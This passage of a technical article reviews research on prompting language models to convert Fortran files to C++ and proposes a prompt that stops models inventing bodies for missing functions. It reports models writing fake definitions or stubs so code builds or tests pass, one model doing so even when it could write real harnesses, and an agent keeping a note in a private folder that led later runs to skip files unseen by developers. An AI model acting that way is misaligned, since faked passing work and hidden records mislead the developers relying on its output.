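| In the project | The index gives one file that the target file can use | Declare the function and call it, without writing a body |
| In a library | A library that the build links contains it | Use the library's header or an agreed C++ replacement, without writing a body |
| In Fortran itself | It is a built-in (intrinsic) function, and nothing in the project overrides it | Convert it to the C++ equivalent, such as `std::exp` for `exp` |
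| Nowhere | Every search fails | Leave the call in place and report the name to a person |

The first three groups can overlap. For example, `gamma` became a built-in function only in Fortran 2008, and an older program may have its own `gamma` that does something else. If the target file declares it `external` or imports it from a module, the project's version is the right one. Otherwise, a modern compiler uses the built-in function, even if the index also lists a `gamma`. A tool that finds both versions should check for that declaration or import before choosing one.

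Some built-in Fortran functions have no direct C++ equivalent, so the model may start writing a helper that the project already has. In one of Dhruv and colleagues' runs, an agent began working out how to reproduce Fortran's `reshape`, which fills arrays in a different order from C++. It stopped because the project already had a C++ container that stores arrays in Fortran's order. An index that covers both the new C++ files and the old Fortran would make such helpers easier to find.

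The fourth group should be very small. If the original program builds, the linker must have found a definition for every function it needed. So when the index has no entry for a function in a working program, the index is probably incomplete, and the next places to look are generated files, renamed imports, macros and libraries. A function is more likely to be missing when the program no longer builds, or when the build never includes the target file. A file left out of the build may not need converting.

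When `damp` is missing, the model can still convert `pair_force`. The Fortran file shows that `damp` takes one double-precision number and returns another, so the C++ file can declare and call it. The linker will then stop with an "undefined reference" error, which is the correct result because the program is incomplete. A stub would remove the error and hide the gap. The report to the developer should give the function's name, the line that calls it, and the places already searched. The developer may know of a source outside the codebase, such as an old backup, a colleague's private library, or a published formula.

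Software can make it easier for an agent to report a problem than to keep trying. CodeScribe's newer agent system has a category for *blockers*, unfinished items that need a person. After several failed attempts in a row, the system instructs the agent to report a blocker instead of continuing.

The same treatment suits a name whose definition is known but whose conversion is unclear. When Dhruv and colleagues' agents converted the file that defines `dp`, their instructions did not cover what it should become in C++. Two of the three CodeScribe runs with Claude Opus 5 made it a type, `double`. The third, along with all three runs with GPT 5.6-Sol, made it an integer. Both versions passed every test because the converted code never used `dp`. But they are incompatible, and later code could depend on either. Only one run, with Claude Code, flagged the file for a person to review.

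That run kept its note in a private memory folder outside the project's shared records. Three later runs read the note and skipped the file's whole directory, and the shared records did not show why. A list of missing and unclear names therefore belongs in the project itself, next to the index, where developers can see it and delete entries they have dealt with.

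## Which facts about the missing code to supply

The index gives the location of `damp`, but the prompt still has to tell the model something about it. That could be a single line or the whole of `damp.f90`. Suppose that whoever converted `damp.f90` also wrote a header, `damp.hpp`. The options are then:

| What to supply | For `damp` | What the model still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Name and location | "`damp` is defined in `damp.f90`" | The argument and return types |
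| Interface | The location and `double damp(double r);` | How callers prepare `r` |
| Header | All of `damp.hpp`, including any types it declares | Which calls have to come first |
| Usage example | A line from another file, such as `w = damp(sqrt(r2));` | Exact types, and other ways to call it |
| Full source | All of `damp.f90` | The code that `damp.f90` itself calls |

No one seems to have compared these options directly for Fortran-to-C++ conversion. The closest evidence comes from a different task, writing test programs for C code.

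### Headers and usage examples

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random or damaged inputs until it fails. The inputs are raw bytes, so each function under test needs a *harness*, a short program that turns the bytes into valid arguments and calls the function. Writing a harness is similar to converting `pair_force`, because the model has to call code that exists elsewhere in the project. If the model invents its own version of the function, the harness doesn't test the real one.

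In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models write harnesses for 85 C functions from 29 open-source projects. The minimal prompt contained the task and the declaration of the function under test. Other prompts added the project's header files, either alone or with one more item: existing code that calls the function, the function's full definition, or an example harness. Each model had three attempts per function. To succeed, a harness had to call the real function, compile, run for 60 seconds without crashing, reach new code as it ran, and pass a final test of its logic. The table shows how many of the 85 functions each model succeeded with.

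| Context | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-Mini | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | 50 | 49 | 49 | 42 |
| Headers | 49 | 55 | 58 | 48 |
| Headers and usage examples | 64 | 67 | 61 | 57 |
| Headers and full definition | 55 | 54 | 60 | 53 |
| Headers and example harness | 54 | 56 | 61 | 52 |

Usage examples helped most, raising the average count across the four models from 52.5 with headers alone to 62.3. The full definition raised it only to 55.5. A definition shows what a function does with its arguments, but a harness also has to build those arguments correctly, and existing calls show how to do that.

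Yang and colleagues then stopped screening out fake definitions and counted how many of the passing harnesses contained one:

| Model | Fakes with declaration only | Fakes with headers and usage examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 56 | 0 of 64 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 10 of 56 | 5 of 70 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13 of 57 | 3 of 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 of 61 | 23 of 70 |

This is the most direct evidence that context reduces invented definitions. For three of the models, the number fell by at least half. The minimal prompt already gave the declaration, so a declaration alone did not stop the models from writing a body. The comparison cannot show whether the headers or the usage examples caused the drop, because the richer prompt added both. The true numbers may also be higher, since the check that Yang and colleagues describe detects only invented definitions with the same name as the function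 under test.

DeepSeek's count hardly changed. The extra context raised its genuine harnesses from 37 to 47, but it still faked the function in about a third of the harnesses that passed. Missing information cannot explain all of these fakes, because the same model with the same context produced 57 genuine harnesses when the test pipeline rejected fakes. So for about ten functions, DeepSeek had apparently submitted a fake even though it could write a real harness. This fits the earlier explanation that models invent code because a made-up body passes the build as well as a real one. If that explanation is right, better context will not fix the problem for every model.

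One missing fact can be enough to make a model invent code. The function `dns_message_parse`, from the internet name server BIND 9, reads a message from a buffer that the caller must first set up with `isc_buffer_init`. The context did not show this step, so the model wrote its own setup function, `create_buffer_mock`, which filled in a field called `data` that the real buffer does not have. It also called two cleanup functions that were either outdated or nonexistent.

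The compiler's errors did not help find the missing fact because they named functions the model had made up or misremembered, and searching the project for those names found nothing useful. Across the study, adding context only at the repair stage gained two or three functions out of 85 on average. The source of `dns_message_parse` might not have helped either, because the caller sets up the buffer.

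The same could happen with `damp`. Suppose the 2.5 in its formula were a setting, and the program had to call `damp_setup(2.5)` before using `damp`. The declaration `double damp(double r);` would be correct, but it wouldn't show the setup call. An excerpt from working code could show both calls.

Other studies also support using examples, particularly for unfamiliar code. In *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), a very small model solved 7.2% of problems on the first try when the prompt gave each function's name, signature and description. It solved 13.1% when the prompt gave usage examples instead, and 4.0% when it gave lists of parameters. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) found that example code was the most useful part of the documentation for less common libraries.

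The advantage of examples depends on which ones are supplied, though. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on two Python libraries too new for them to have learned. One prompt gave exact specifications of every function the problem needed, and another gave four solved problems. With numba-cuda, a library for programming graphics processors, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 31% of problems from the examples and 25% from the specifications. With the array library ndonnx, the specifications did better, by 53% to 42%. The search chose examples whose task descriptions resembled the new problem's, so they may not have called the functions it needed. For `pair_force`, a useful example has to contain a call to `damp`.

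### Interfaces and full source

*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) tests whether models need the bodies of the functions their code calls. In its benchmark, RepoExec, a model writes 355 Python functions from real projects. Each prompt includes the project code that the original solution uses, either as full source, as signatures (the lines that give each function's name and arguments) with documentation comments, or as signatures alone. The prompts average 363, 253 and 180 tokens respectively.

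Passing tests does not show whether a model used the code it was given, so Hai and colleagues also measured a *dependency invocation rate*:

$$\text{DIR} = \frac{|D_g \cap D_s|}{|D_s|}$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of project names supplied in the prompt and $D_g$ is the set of names in the model's output. If the prompt supplies four functions and the output contains three of them, the rate is 75%.

Supplying the functions' full source gave the best test results. CodeLlama-13B-Python solved 38.7% of the problems with full source and 35.7% with signatures alone. Including the function bodies did not make the model use more of the functions, since its invocation rate was 62.3% with full source and 62.7% with signatures alone. Signatures with comments did worse than either, perhaps because the models treated the listed functions as examples to imitate.

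Training also reduced the benefit of supplying full source code. After Hai and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on code that uses project functions, it solved 27.3% of problems when given only signatures, up from 23.3% before training, and 28.5% when given full source.

The invocation rate is a weak measure of whether models invent code, because it only checks whether a name appears in the output. A model that wrote its own `damp` and then called it would score 100%. Hai and colleagues did find models rewriting functions whose code was already in the prompt.

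A newer benchmark, RepoReuse, closes that loophole by not counting a call as reuse if the agent has redefined the function under the same name. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark to measure how reuse changes as a project grows. It has 75 chains of tasks in five established Python libraries, and each chain has five turns. In every turn, an agent adds a file with three new functions. The code stays in the project for later turns, but each turn starts a new session, so the agent doesn't remember the earlier ones.

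GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks along with reference solutions that call existing code. From the second turn on, the average solution calls 1.9 functions from the original project and 2.4 that the agent was asked to write in earlier turns. The task descriptions list the interfaces of the agent's earlier functions and encourage reuse, but they never name the original project functions, so the agent has to find those.

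Ma and colleagues ran four models in two agent programs for a total of 3,000 turns. They measured how many of the reference solution's functions the agent called, and how many it had opened and read in that turn. They counted a function as reimplemented if the agent did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions called inside it. They applied this test only to functions that contain at least three such calls.

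| Average over all models and agent programs | Start | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original project functions read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Original project functions reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own functions reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains containing a reimplementation | 13.8% | 50.8% |

As the chains went on, the agents read much less of the original project but reused it only slightly less, possibly because they copied calls from their own earlier files. Reading code was not enough to make an agent call it. Every combination of model and agent program read at least 98.9% of the functions the agents had written themselves, yet reuse of those functions fell more than reuse of the original project.

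In one chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function called `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from its values. The next task needed the same calculation and listed the function's interface. The agent read the source in full, then reimplemented the logic in a 262-line file. The reference solution was 68 lines because it called the existing function. The agent's version passed all ten tests.

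Ma and colleagues also varied the notes in the prompt about the agent's earlier functions. They ran all 75 chains with each type of note, using one model, Qwen3.7-plus, in one agent program, OpenCode. The interface note gave each function's module, name, signature, return value and behavior. The source note contained the agent's earlier files in full. The project contained those files in every run.

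| Note about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Original project functions read | Chains with a reimplementation by turn 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| Interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Full source | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

The interface note more than doubled reuse, while the much longer source note had almost no effect. But Ma and colleagues point out that only the interface note encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, so the encouragement may account for some of the gain. All three prompts, however, included a general suggestion to reuse existing modules where it made sense. The interface note also began by stating that the repository already contained these modules, whereas the source note described them as files submitted in earlier rounds. A fairer test would use the same opening sentences in both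 notes.

The interface note also had a drawback. When the agent had the note, it opened about half as many files per turn, and its reuse of original project functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. It seems to have relied on the list instead of exploring. A prompt that lists only some of a target file's external functions could therefore make the model more likely to overlook the others.

The results of RepoExec and RepoReuse can be reconciled. RepoExec's prompts were short, and a function's body could reveal behavior that its signature did not. RepoReuse's agents could open the source at any time, so pasting it into the prompt gave them little new information. Neither benchmark supports the idea that putting more source code in the prompt leads to more reuse.

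### When extra context misleads or goes unused

Outdated context can be worse than none. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 cases in which a Python project had changed the arguments of a helper function. The study asked two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1-mini, to write code that calls the helper. The prompts did not indicate whether the supplied signature was current.

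| Signature in the prompt | Outdated calls, Qwen | Outdated calls, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| None | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

With no signature, each model wrote only one correct call, so omitting the signature did not solve the problem. The models' other attempts matched neither version of the helper. When given the old signature, they instead wrote plausible calls to a version that no longer existed, and most of these calls left out a newly added argument. In one case, the old signature also led Qwen to invent a definition by writing a local copy of the helper in its old form. When the prompt contained both signatures, their order made no difference to the totals. The sample is small and neither model is recent, and marking the current version in the prompt might have prevented many of the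 errors.

Context can become outdated during code conversion. Suppose someone converts `damp.f90` and makes the cutoff distance an argument, so the new declaration is `double damp(double r, double cutoff);`. The Fortran file still shows one argument. If the prompt gives only the old interface, the model will probably declare and call a one-argument `damp`. The file will compile, but linking will fail because that function no longer exists. An easy way to avoid this is to take each declaration from the current C++ file just before the model needs it.

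Models can also ignore accurate context. When Zhang and colleagues gave small models exact specifications, the models made up far fewer function names but still often failed to combine the real functions correctly. Calls to nonexistent ndonnx functions fell from 26.3% of library calls to 1.6%, yet the models used only 47% of the functions that the problems required. In one case, the specifications stated that `multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array and that `asarray` creates one, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B called `multiply` without the conversion, and the code failed.

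Adding the source code of those functions sometimes made the results much worse. On numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 25.0% of problems on the first try when given specifications, but only 5.1% when given the source code as well. On ndonnx, adding the source code made almost no difference. The models tested are far smaller than current leading ones, which may handle long source files better.

Irrelevant material can cause a model to add unneeded calls. When Zhang and colleagues used a search tool to add numba-cuda documentation to ordinary Python problems that did not need the library, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first-try success fell from 85.4% to 59.0%. In one problem, Llama-3.1-8B tried to use a graphics processor to check whether all the keys in a dictionary were in the same letter case. Documentation for an unrelated numerical library could cause the same sort of mistake with `pair_force`.

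Context can look relevant but lack the facts needed to write the code. *Rivet* (2026) calls this *context utility dilution*. For example, a prompt might include five files about damping but not the declaration of `damp`.

The simplest alternative to choosing which facts to supply is to supply everything. Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) tested this in *RECUBE* with 366 Python files. They removed the imports and function bodies from one file at a time, then asked models to rebuild it from the surrounding code and documentation, which averaged 71,000 tokens. GPT-5 did best, but only 37.6% of the files it rebuilt passed every test. It did worse on tests of how other files use the rebuilt code than on tests of the file's internal logic.

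GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model, did slightly better with tools that showed which files call the missing code. With these tools it passed every test for 38.8% of files, compared with 33.4% when it received all the code at once and 31.2% when it searched the project with ordinary commands. These results show that a model can have all the surrounding code and still fail to use it well. They do not predict success at conversion, where the model has the original file and does not need to work out what it does.

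Long context is not always harmful, however. When Hong and colleagues roughly doubled the average amount of code, GPT-5 Mini's average test score rose by one percentage point. Devstral's fell by 16 points, mainly because many of the prompts no longer fit within its smaller input limit. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) also found that code models could extract useful information from longer context when only some of it was relevant. It measured whether the output exactly matched the original code, so it does not show how often models invented functions. By contrast, *AOCI* (2026) cites tests in which 18 leading models performed worse as their inputs grew.

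A very small program may not need any selection. Farrukh and colleagues gave an agent all of CircularBuffer, a small C project, in one prompt, and the Rust version compiled and passed all its tests.

### A budget for `pair_force`

These results favor a short entry for each external function. For `damp`, it could be:

```
Function:     damp
Original:     src/damp.f90
Converted:    src/damp.cpp (include "damp.hpp")
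Declaration:  double damp(double r);
Meaning:      factor from 0 to 1; r is the distance, not its square
Example:      w = damp(std::sqrt(r2));   // from energy.cpp
```

Assuming 10 tokens per line of code or text, the entry takes about 60 tokens. The source of `damp.f90` is only about six lines long and uses about the same number, so supplying the entry instead saves no tokens for this one function.

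The difference appears in larger files. Take a program the size of MCFM, with 475 files of 60 lines each, and a target file that calls eight external functions, each in its own file. The target file itself takes 600 tokens. The extra context would cost:

| Context supplied | Extra tokens for `pair_force` | Extra tokens for the larger file |
|---|---|---|
| One-line locations | 10 | 80 |
| Six-line entries | 60 | 480 |
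| Full source of the external functions | 60 | 4,800 |
| That source, plus the source of everything it calls | 60 | 43,200 |
| The whole program | 285,000 | 285,000 |

The fourth row assumes that each of the eight functions calls eight more in separate files, which gives 8 + 64 = 72 files of 600 tokens. In real programs, many of these calls go to the same functions, so the total would usually be lower. But each function body pasted into the prompt can call other functions that the model has not seen, and the prompt then has to cover those too.

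Some models accept a million tokens or more, so the whole program would fit. But sending it with each of the 475 files would use about 135 million input tokens, compared with about half a million for sending only the target files and short entries.

A reasonable default is to add information in this order, stopping when the model has enough to write the call:

1. The location of every external function, and whether someone has already converted it.
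2. The current C++ declaration, the header to include, and any types that the declaration uses.
3. A one-line description of what the function does, with units and any arguments it changes.
4. One real call from current code, including any setup that has to come before it.
5. The function's source, if the correct call depends on something that the other items don't show.

The first two items should cover all the external functions and connect each old name to its new one. A partial list may draw the model's attention away from the functions it omits. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) describes a C function, `authenticate_stream`, that relies on code in other modules. A direct translation failed to compile, partly because the model did not have the modules' interfaces. A system that supplied the matching Rust dependencies produced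 correct calls such as `crypto::hash`. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) puts the complete C signature in a comment beside each unfinished Rust function, so the model has both versions.

If nobody has converted `damp` yet, the entry can give its Fortran interface and the C++ declaration the project plans to use. It should label the C++ declaration as planned so that the model does not include a nonexistent header.

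A missing function's source is most often necessary for old Fortran. A Fortran function can change the variables that its caller passes in, and older code often does not declare which ones. If `damp` changed `r`, the C++ declaration would need `double& r` instead of `double r`, and only the body of `damp` would show this. The prompt for converting `pair_force` still may not need to include that body. A parser or a person can check it once and add "does not change `r`" to the entry for `damp`, which every later prompt can reuse.

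## Wording the prompt and fixing the output format

The entry for `damp` covers one missing function. The rest of the prompt has to specify which code to convert, what to leave alone, what to do about a function that has no entry, and where to put the result. CodeScribe's prompt is a useful starting point because Dhruv and Dubey describe its parts in detail and used it to convert a whole program.

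### How CodeScribe builds a prompt

The main part is the *seed prompt*, a conversation that the developer writes in advance and saves in a text file, including the model's replies. It opens with the rules for conversion, followed by a short reply from the model asking for a test problem. Next come a typical Fortran file and the model's second reply, a correct C++ version of that file. CodeScribe adds the target file at the end, so it comes right after a worked example in the format the developer wants.

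Each group of files with similar code gets its own seed prompt. An example in the prompt can show what is awkward to state as a rule, such as that a call to an external function stays a call, with no body for it in the answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a similar approach, in which a researcher gives open models pieces of Fortran together with C++ translations by a skilled programmer. Imai, Kawai and colleagues found in *Practical Viability of Translating Legacy Fortran Code to C++* that custom prompts made translation more accurate, although even the latest model they tried was less than 100% accurate.

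According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a request that ends with a partial reply for the model to continue. Earlier in the conversation, where CodeScribe puts them, they still accept replies written on the model's behalf.

The second part of the prompt is the rough C++ draft with its comments about external names. CodeScribe makes this draft with a script rather than a language model, and the script also converts the variable declarations and adds header files. One comment covers names that the Fortran declares as variables but uses as functions. It tells the model to treat them as external or statement functions, and adds that external functions "are available in header files".

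The third part is a set of tags. CodeScribe puts the Fortran between `<source>` tags and the draft between `<draft>` tags. It instructs the model to return two files, with the C++ between `<csource>` tags and the Fortran interface, a thin layer that lets the remaining Fortran code call the new C++, between `<fsource>` tags. A script can then save each file and discard any commentary around it. Tags don't keep out unrequested code, however, because a demonstration main program inside `<csource>` would end up in the C++ file.

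In Dhruv and Dubey's test on four external functions, the model avoided declaring them when it had the draft comments. Without the comments, it wrote:

```cpp
std::complex<double> L0, L1, Lsm1, lnrat;
l12 = lnrat(musq, -s(j1, j2));
```

Dhruv and Dubey say that such declarations cause link errors in C++, but a compiler would normally reject this code before linking, since a complex number cannot take arguments. They don't report how often hallucinations still occurred with the comments. The excerpt shows functions turned into variables, with no made-up bodies, so it is better evidence of redeclaration than of invented definitions. The comment's general wording may explain some of the remaining hallucinations, since the model still had to infer whether each name was an external function or a statement function.

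### The five-model comparison

Dhruv and Dubey also gave one MCFM file to CodeLlama-7B, CodeLlama-34B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and timed how long a developer needed to review and test the results. This took about 20 minutes for each of the two 7B models, under 7 minutes for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o.

Much of the difference came from how well the models followed the output format. CodeLlama-7B left out the Fortran interface and the tags. Mistral-7B used the tags but filled the interface slot with code copied from the original Fortran file. GPT-3.5 Turbo filled every slot correctly but turned the statement function `zab2` into an array, because it applied the seed prompt's instructions for arrays to it. GPT-4o turned `zab2` into a C++ function but called it immediately and stored the result, so later lines that needed to call it with different arguments reused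 the same value.

These rankings are now only of historical interest. *LLMs Evaluation for Fortran HPC Code Generation and Translation* (Marzlin, Ghenai and Dauptain, 2026) tested 45 models, including much newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but later releases have overtaken those too. The study covers writing Fortran and translating GPU instructions within Fortran, so its results cannot directly update the C++ ones. One of its translation prompts does show how a developer could accidentally request unwanted code. The prompt supplied a short loop and asked for "a complete program" that reads the data, runs the loop and prints the answer. That suits a benchmark, but a developer who reused the wording for `pair_force` would be requesting a demonstration main program.

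### What each instruction prevents

Four kinds of instruction are useful for code conversion, and each has its own side effect.

| Instruction | Wording for `pair_force` | What it prevents | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Convert `src/force.f90` only" | Refactoring and conversion of other files | The model may leave out a wrapper that the build needs |
| Prohibition | "Do not add a main program, tests or examples" | Demonstration main programs | None for `damp`, but no help with it either |
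| Permission | "If a function has no entry, declare it and keep the call" | Invented definitions and stubs | The model may leave difficult code unconverted |
| Required list | "List each such function under `unresolved`" | Gaps that nobody notices | A developer may trust an incomplete list |

*EYWA* (Mondal, Varghese and colleagues, 2023) describes an early prompt from software testing that combined most of these. The system used GPT-4 to write simplified C versions of internet protocols, from which another program generated test cases. It requested one function at a time. If that function could call a helper, the prompt included the helper's declaration and a description of it, but not its body. GPT-4 therefore had to write the function without seeing the helper's code, like a model converting `pair_force` without seeing `damp.f90`.

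The instructions sent with every request limited the model to the function marked "implement me" and told it not to change the supplied types or declarations. They said of helpers, "There is no need to define them", because the user would do that later. They also prohibited a `main()` function and examples, and ended with a sample input and output.

Only one of the resulting C programs failed to compile. There were about 130 programs if each of the 13 protocol models had the usual ten versions. Eywa assembles the functions into a program with its own `main`, so a second `main` or a second copy of a helper would normally have caused a compiler error. GPT-4 therefore probably added either one very rarely, unless Eywa removed extra functions first. Every request contained all the rules, so we can't tell from this result which ones mattered.

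The evidence is better for one prohibition, a ban on `strtok`, a C function that splits text. GPT-4 had several times written faulty code because it misunderstood the function's side effects, and Mondal and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a line to the prompt that banned it. But the same line told the model to write its own replacement. In a conversion prompt, "implement your own" would invite the kind of function the developer is trying to avoid.

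Eywa's prompt does not require a list of unresolved names and does not need one, because the user decides in advance which helpers exist. Someone converting old Fortran can't be as sure that the index is complete.

### Prohibitions and facts

A developer can keep the model from writing `damp` by forbidding it ("do not define `damp`") or by stating a fact ("`damp.cpp` defines `damp`, and the build links that file"). Anthropic advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do, and giving the reason for a rule. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. Anthropic's Chinese-language guide *提示 Claude Sonnet 5* recommends positive examples over "don't" instructions for reducing wordiness. Both recommendations concern the style of the answer, and neither comes with measurements.

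For `damp`, stating the fact is more useful than a bare prohibition, which doesn't specify the header to include. The fact also covers cases the developer did not think to forbid. That the build links `damp.cpp` is a reason to avoid a `static` copy and a stub as well as an ordinary second definition.

The companies still recommend prohibitions, however. OpenAI (2025) warned that GPT-5.2 could produce more code than a design called for, and recommended explicitly forbidding extra features. Its sample prompt for web interfaces includes "Implement EXACTLY and ONLY what the user requests." Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to add extra files and unnecessary abstractions, and it suggests mostly a list of things not to do. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a shorter list for a later model. Prohibitions seem most useful for additions that could take many forms, such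 as tests, examples and tidying.

A direct test would convert the same files with the prohibition alone, the fact alone, both, and neither. Until someone runs this test, it makes sense to include both, since together they add only a line or two. Neither is certain to work. In the fuzzing study, DeepSeek V3.2 kept submitting fake functions even when it had the headers and usage examples.

More rules do not necessarily improve a prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes removing over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Many of the old rules were too broad or contradicted each other. For example, one part of a request might ask for documentation while another forbade comments. Anthropic replaced its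 limits on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* likewise recommends describing the desired outcome and dropping old instructions about process, which can add noise.

These cuts removed general guidance that a better model can do without. The location of `damp` is private information that a model cannot work out by reasoning, so it should be among the last things to cut.

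The worked example in a seed prompt is harder to judge because Anthropic's advice on examples is mixed. Its general guide calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, but the July 2026 article reports that examples of how to use a tool confined its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. In code conversion, developers often want a narrow range, since later files should look like earlier ones. The larger risk is that the model applies a pattern to code it doesn't fit, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with `zab2`. A good example file would therefore contain an array, a statement function and a call to an external function, each with its correct C++ form.

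The standing instructions of the agent running the conversion are also worth checking. In a sample published for GPT-5, OpenAI tells the model to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it afterwards instead of asking about it. An agent following that instruction could write `exp(-r)` for `damp` and note that it had done so. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI later advised being explicit about when to continue and when to ask for help. Requiring a list of unresolved names avoids much of the conflict between continuing and asking, because the model can finish the file without stopping to ask or making up a formula.

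### A complete prompt for `pair_force`

This prompt assumes that someone has already converted `damp.f90`, and that some Fortran files still call `pair_force`.

```
<task>
Convert one file of a larger Fortran program to C++. The build compiles this
file separately and links it with the rest of the program, which already has
a main function and tests. Fortran code in other files still calls pair_force,
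so the new version also needs a Fortran interface.
</task>

<external_functions>
Function:     damp
Original:     src/damp.f90
Converted:    src/damp.cpp (include "damp.hpp")
Declaration:  double damp(double r);
Meaning:      factor from 0 to 1; r is the distance, not its square
Example:      w = damp(std::sqrt(r2));   // from energy.cpp
</external_functions>

<source file="src/force.f90">
subroutine pair_force(r, q, f)
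  implicit none
  double precision, intent(in)  :: r, q
  double precision, intent(out) :: f
  double precision :: damp
  f = q * damp(r) / r**2
end subroutine pair_force
</source>

<draft file="src/force.cpp">
#include "damp.hpp"
// damp is a function in src/damp.cpp, not a variable.
void pair_force(double r, double q, double& f) {
    f = q * damp(r) / r**2;   // still Fortran
}
</draft>

<rules>
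- Convert every statement in the source file, including any functions that
  the file itself defines.
- Keep the function name and arguments shown in the draft.
- Call the functions listed under external_functions. Their bodies stay in
  their own files.
- If the source calls a function that is not listed there, not defined in this
  file and not built into Fortran, declare it with the types the Fortran shows,
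  keep the call, and name it under unresolved. Do not write a body for it.
  A link error is the correct result in that case.
- Do not add a main program, tests or usage examples.
</rules>

<output_format>
<csource>complete force.cpp, with an extern "C" function named
pair_force_wrapper that calls pair_force</csource>
<fsource>complete force_fi.f90, containing a Fortran pair_force that calls
pair_force_wrapper</fsource>
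<unresolved>each unresolved function and the line that calls it, or
"none"</unresolved>
</output_format>
```

The task description includes the reasons for the rules that come later. It says that the build links this file with others, so the file doesn't need to run alone. It also mentions the existing `main` function, which makes a demonstration unnecessary, and the remaining Fortran callers, which are why the output must include a second file, the wrapper. Without the sentence about those callers, the wrapper could look like the extra code that the rules forbid.

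The external-function entry comes from the previous section. The whole Fortran file follows, because any mistake the script made would be hard to see from the draft alone. The draft sets the C++ arguments so that other converted files can rely on them, and its comment clarifies the misleading Fortran line `double precision :: damp`. The model still has to convert the expression `r**2`, which is not valid C++.

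The completeness rule comes first so that the later limits don't read as a request for less code. The second rule prevents interface changes, such as the error codes that the Fortran developer's AI added to the NASA routines. The third covers `damp`. The fourth covers anything the index missed, and it mentions a link error because models strongly tend to write code that builds.

The output slots follow CodeScribe's, with `unresolved` added. Asking for "none" when there is nothing to report makes an empty list distinguishable from a forgotten one. A correct `force.cpp` would be:

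```cpp
#include "damp.hpp"

void pair_force(double r, double q, double& f) {
    f = q * damp(r) / (r * r);
}

extern "C" void pair_force_wrapper(double r, double q, double* f) {
    pair_force(r, q, *f);
}
```

The `extern "C"` line lets Fortran call the wrapper by a simple name. In the other file, `force_fi.f90`, a short Fortran subroutine named `pair_force` passes its arguments to the wrapper. That file has to replace `force.f90` in the build, or the linker will find two Fortran versions of `pair_force`.

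A quick way to test the prompt on the seven-line file is to delete the entry for `damp` and the two draft lines that mention its files, then run the prompt again. The model should now write `double damp(double r);` itself and list `damp` as unresolved. If it writes a body for `damp`, the fourth rule isn't working for that model.

Only the function names, the external-function entries, the source and the draft change for the next target file, and a script can fill in all of them. Anthropic recommends putting material longer than about 20,000 tokens above the instructions. This prompt already does that with everything except the task description.

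### Testing the instructions before using them

A prompt that the developer finds clear may still mislead the model. Dubey and Dhruv found this when they used language models to write a new routine for Flash-X, a physics simulation program. The routine copies particles near the edge of one block of the simulated space into neighbouring blocks. Their first prompt prescribed how to label a particle's position along each axis. They concluded that so much detail hid the purpose of the code and led to hallucinations wherever the specification was slightly wrong. Letting the model choose how to label positions worked better with ChatGPT, but not with a second model, Kimi.

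Correcting the code afterwards was also difficult, and Dubey and Dhruv often had to start a new conversation. They finally succeeded by asking ChatGPT to explain the problem before writing any code. Its explanation allowed for up to 8 copies of a particle in two dimensions and 27 in three. They replied in one message that a particle can be near only one side along each axis, so the maximums were 3 and 7, and the model corrected its plan. They then saved the corrected conversation as a CodeScribe prompt, which produced working code with ChatGPT, Kimi and CodeLlama.

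This test covered one routine and involved writing new code instead of converting it, but the method is easy to adapt. Before converting `force.f90`, a developer can ask the model to list the functions the file calls, where each is defined, and which ones it would write itself. If `damp` is among the functions to write, the prompt needs work. Doing this for all 475 files would be slow, so a developer could check one file in each group while writing the seed prompt. The request should be for a plan, because Anthropic warns that asking Claude Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal.

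### When the model writes too little

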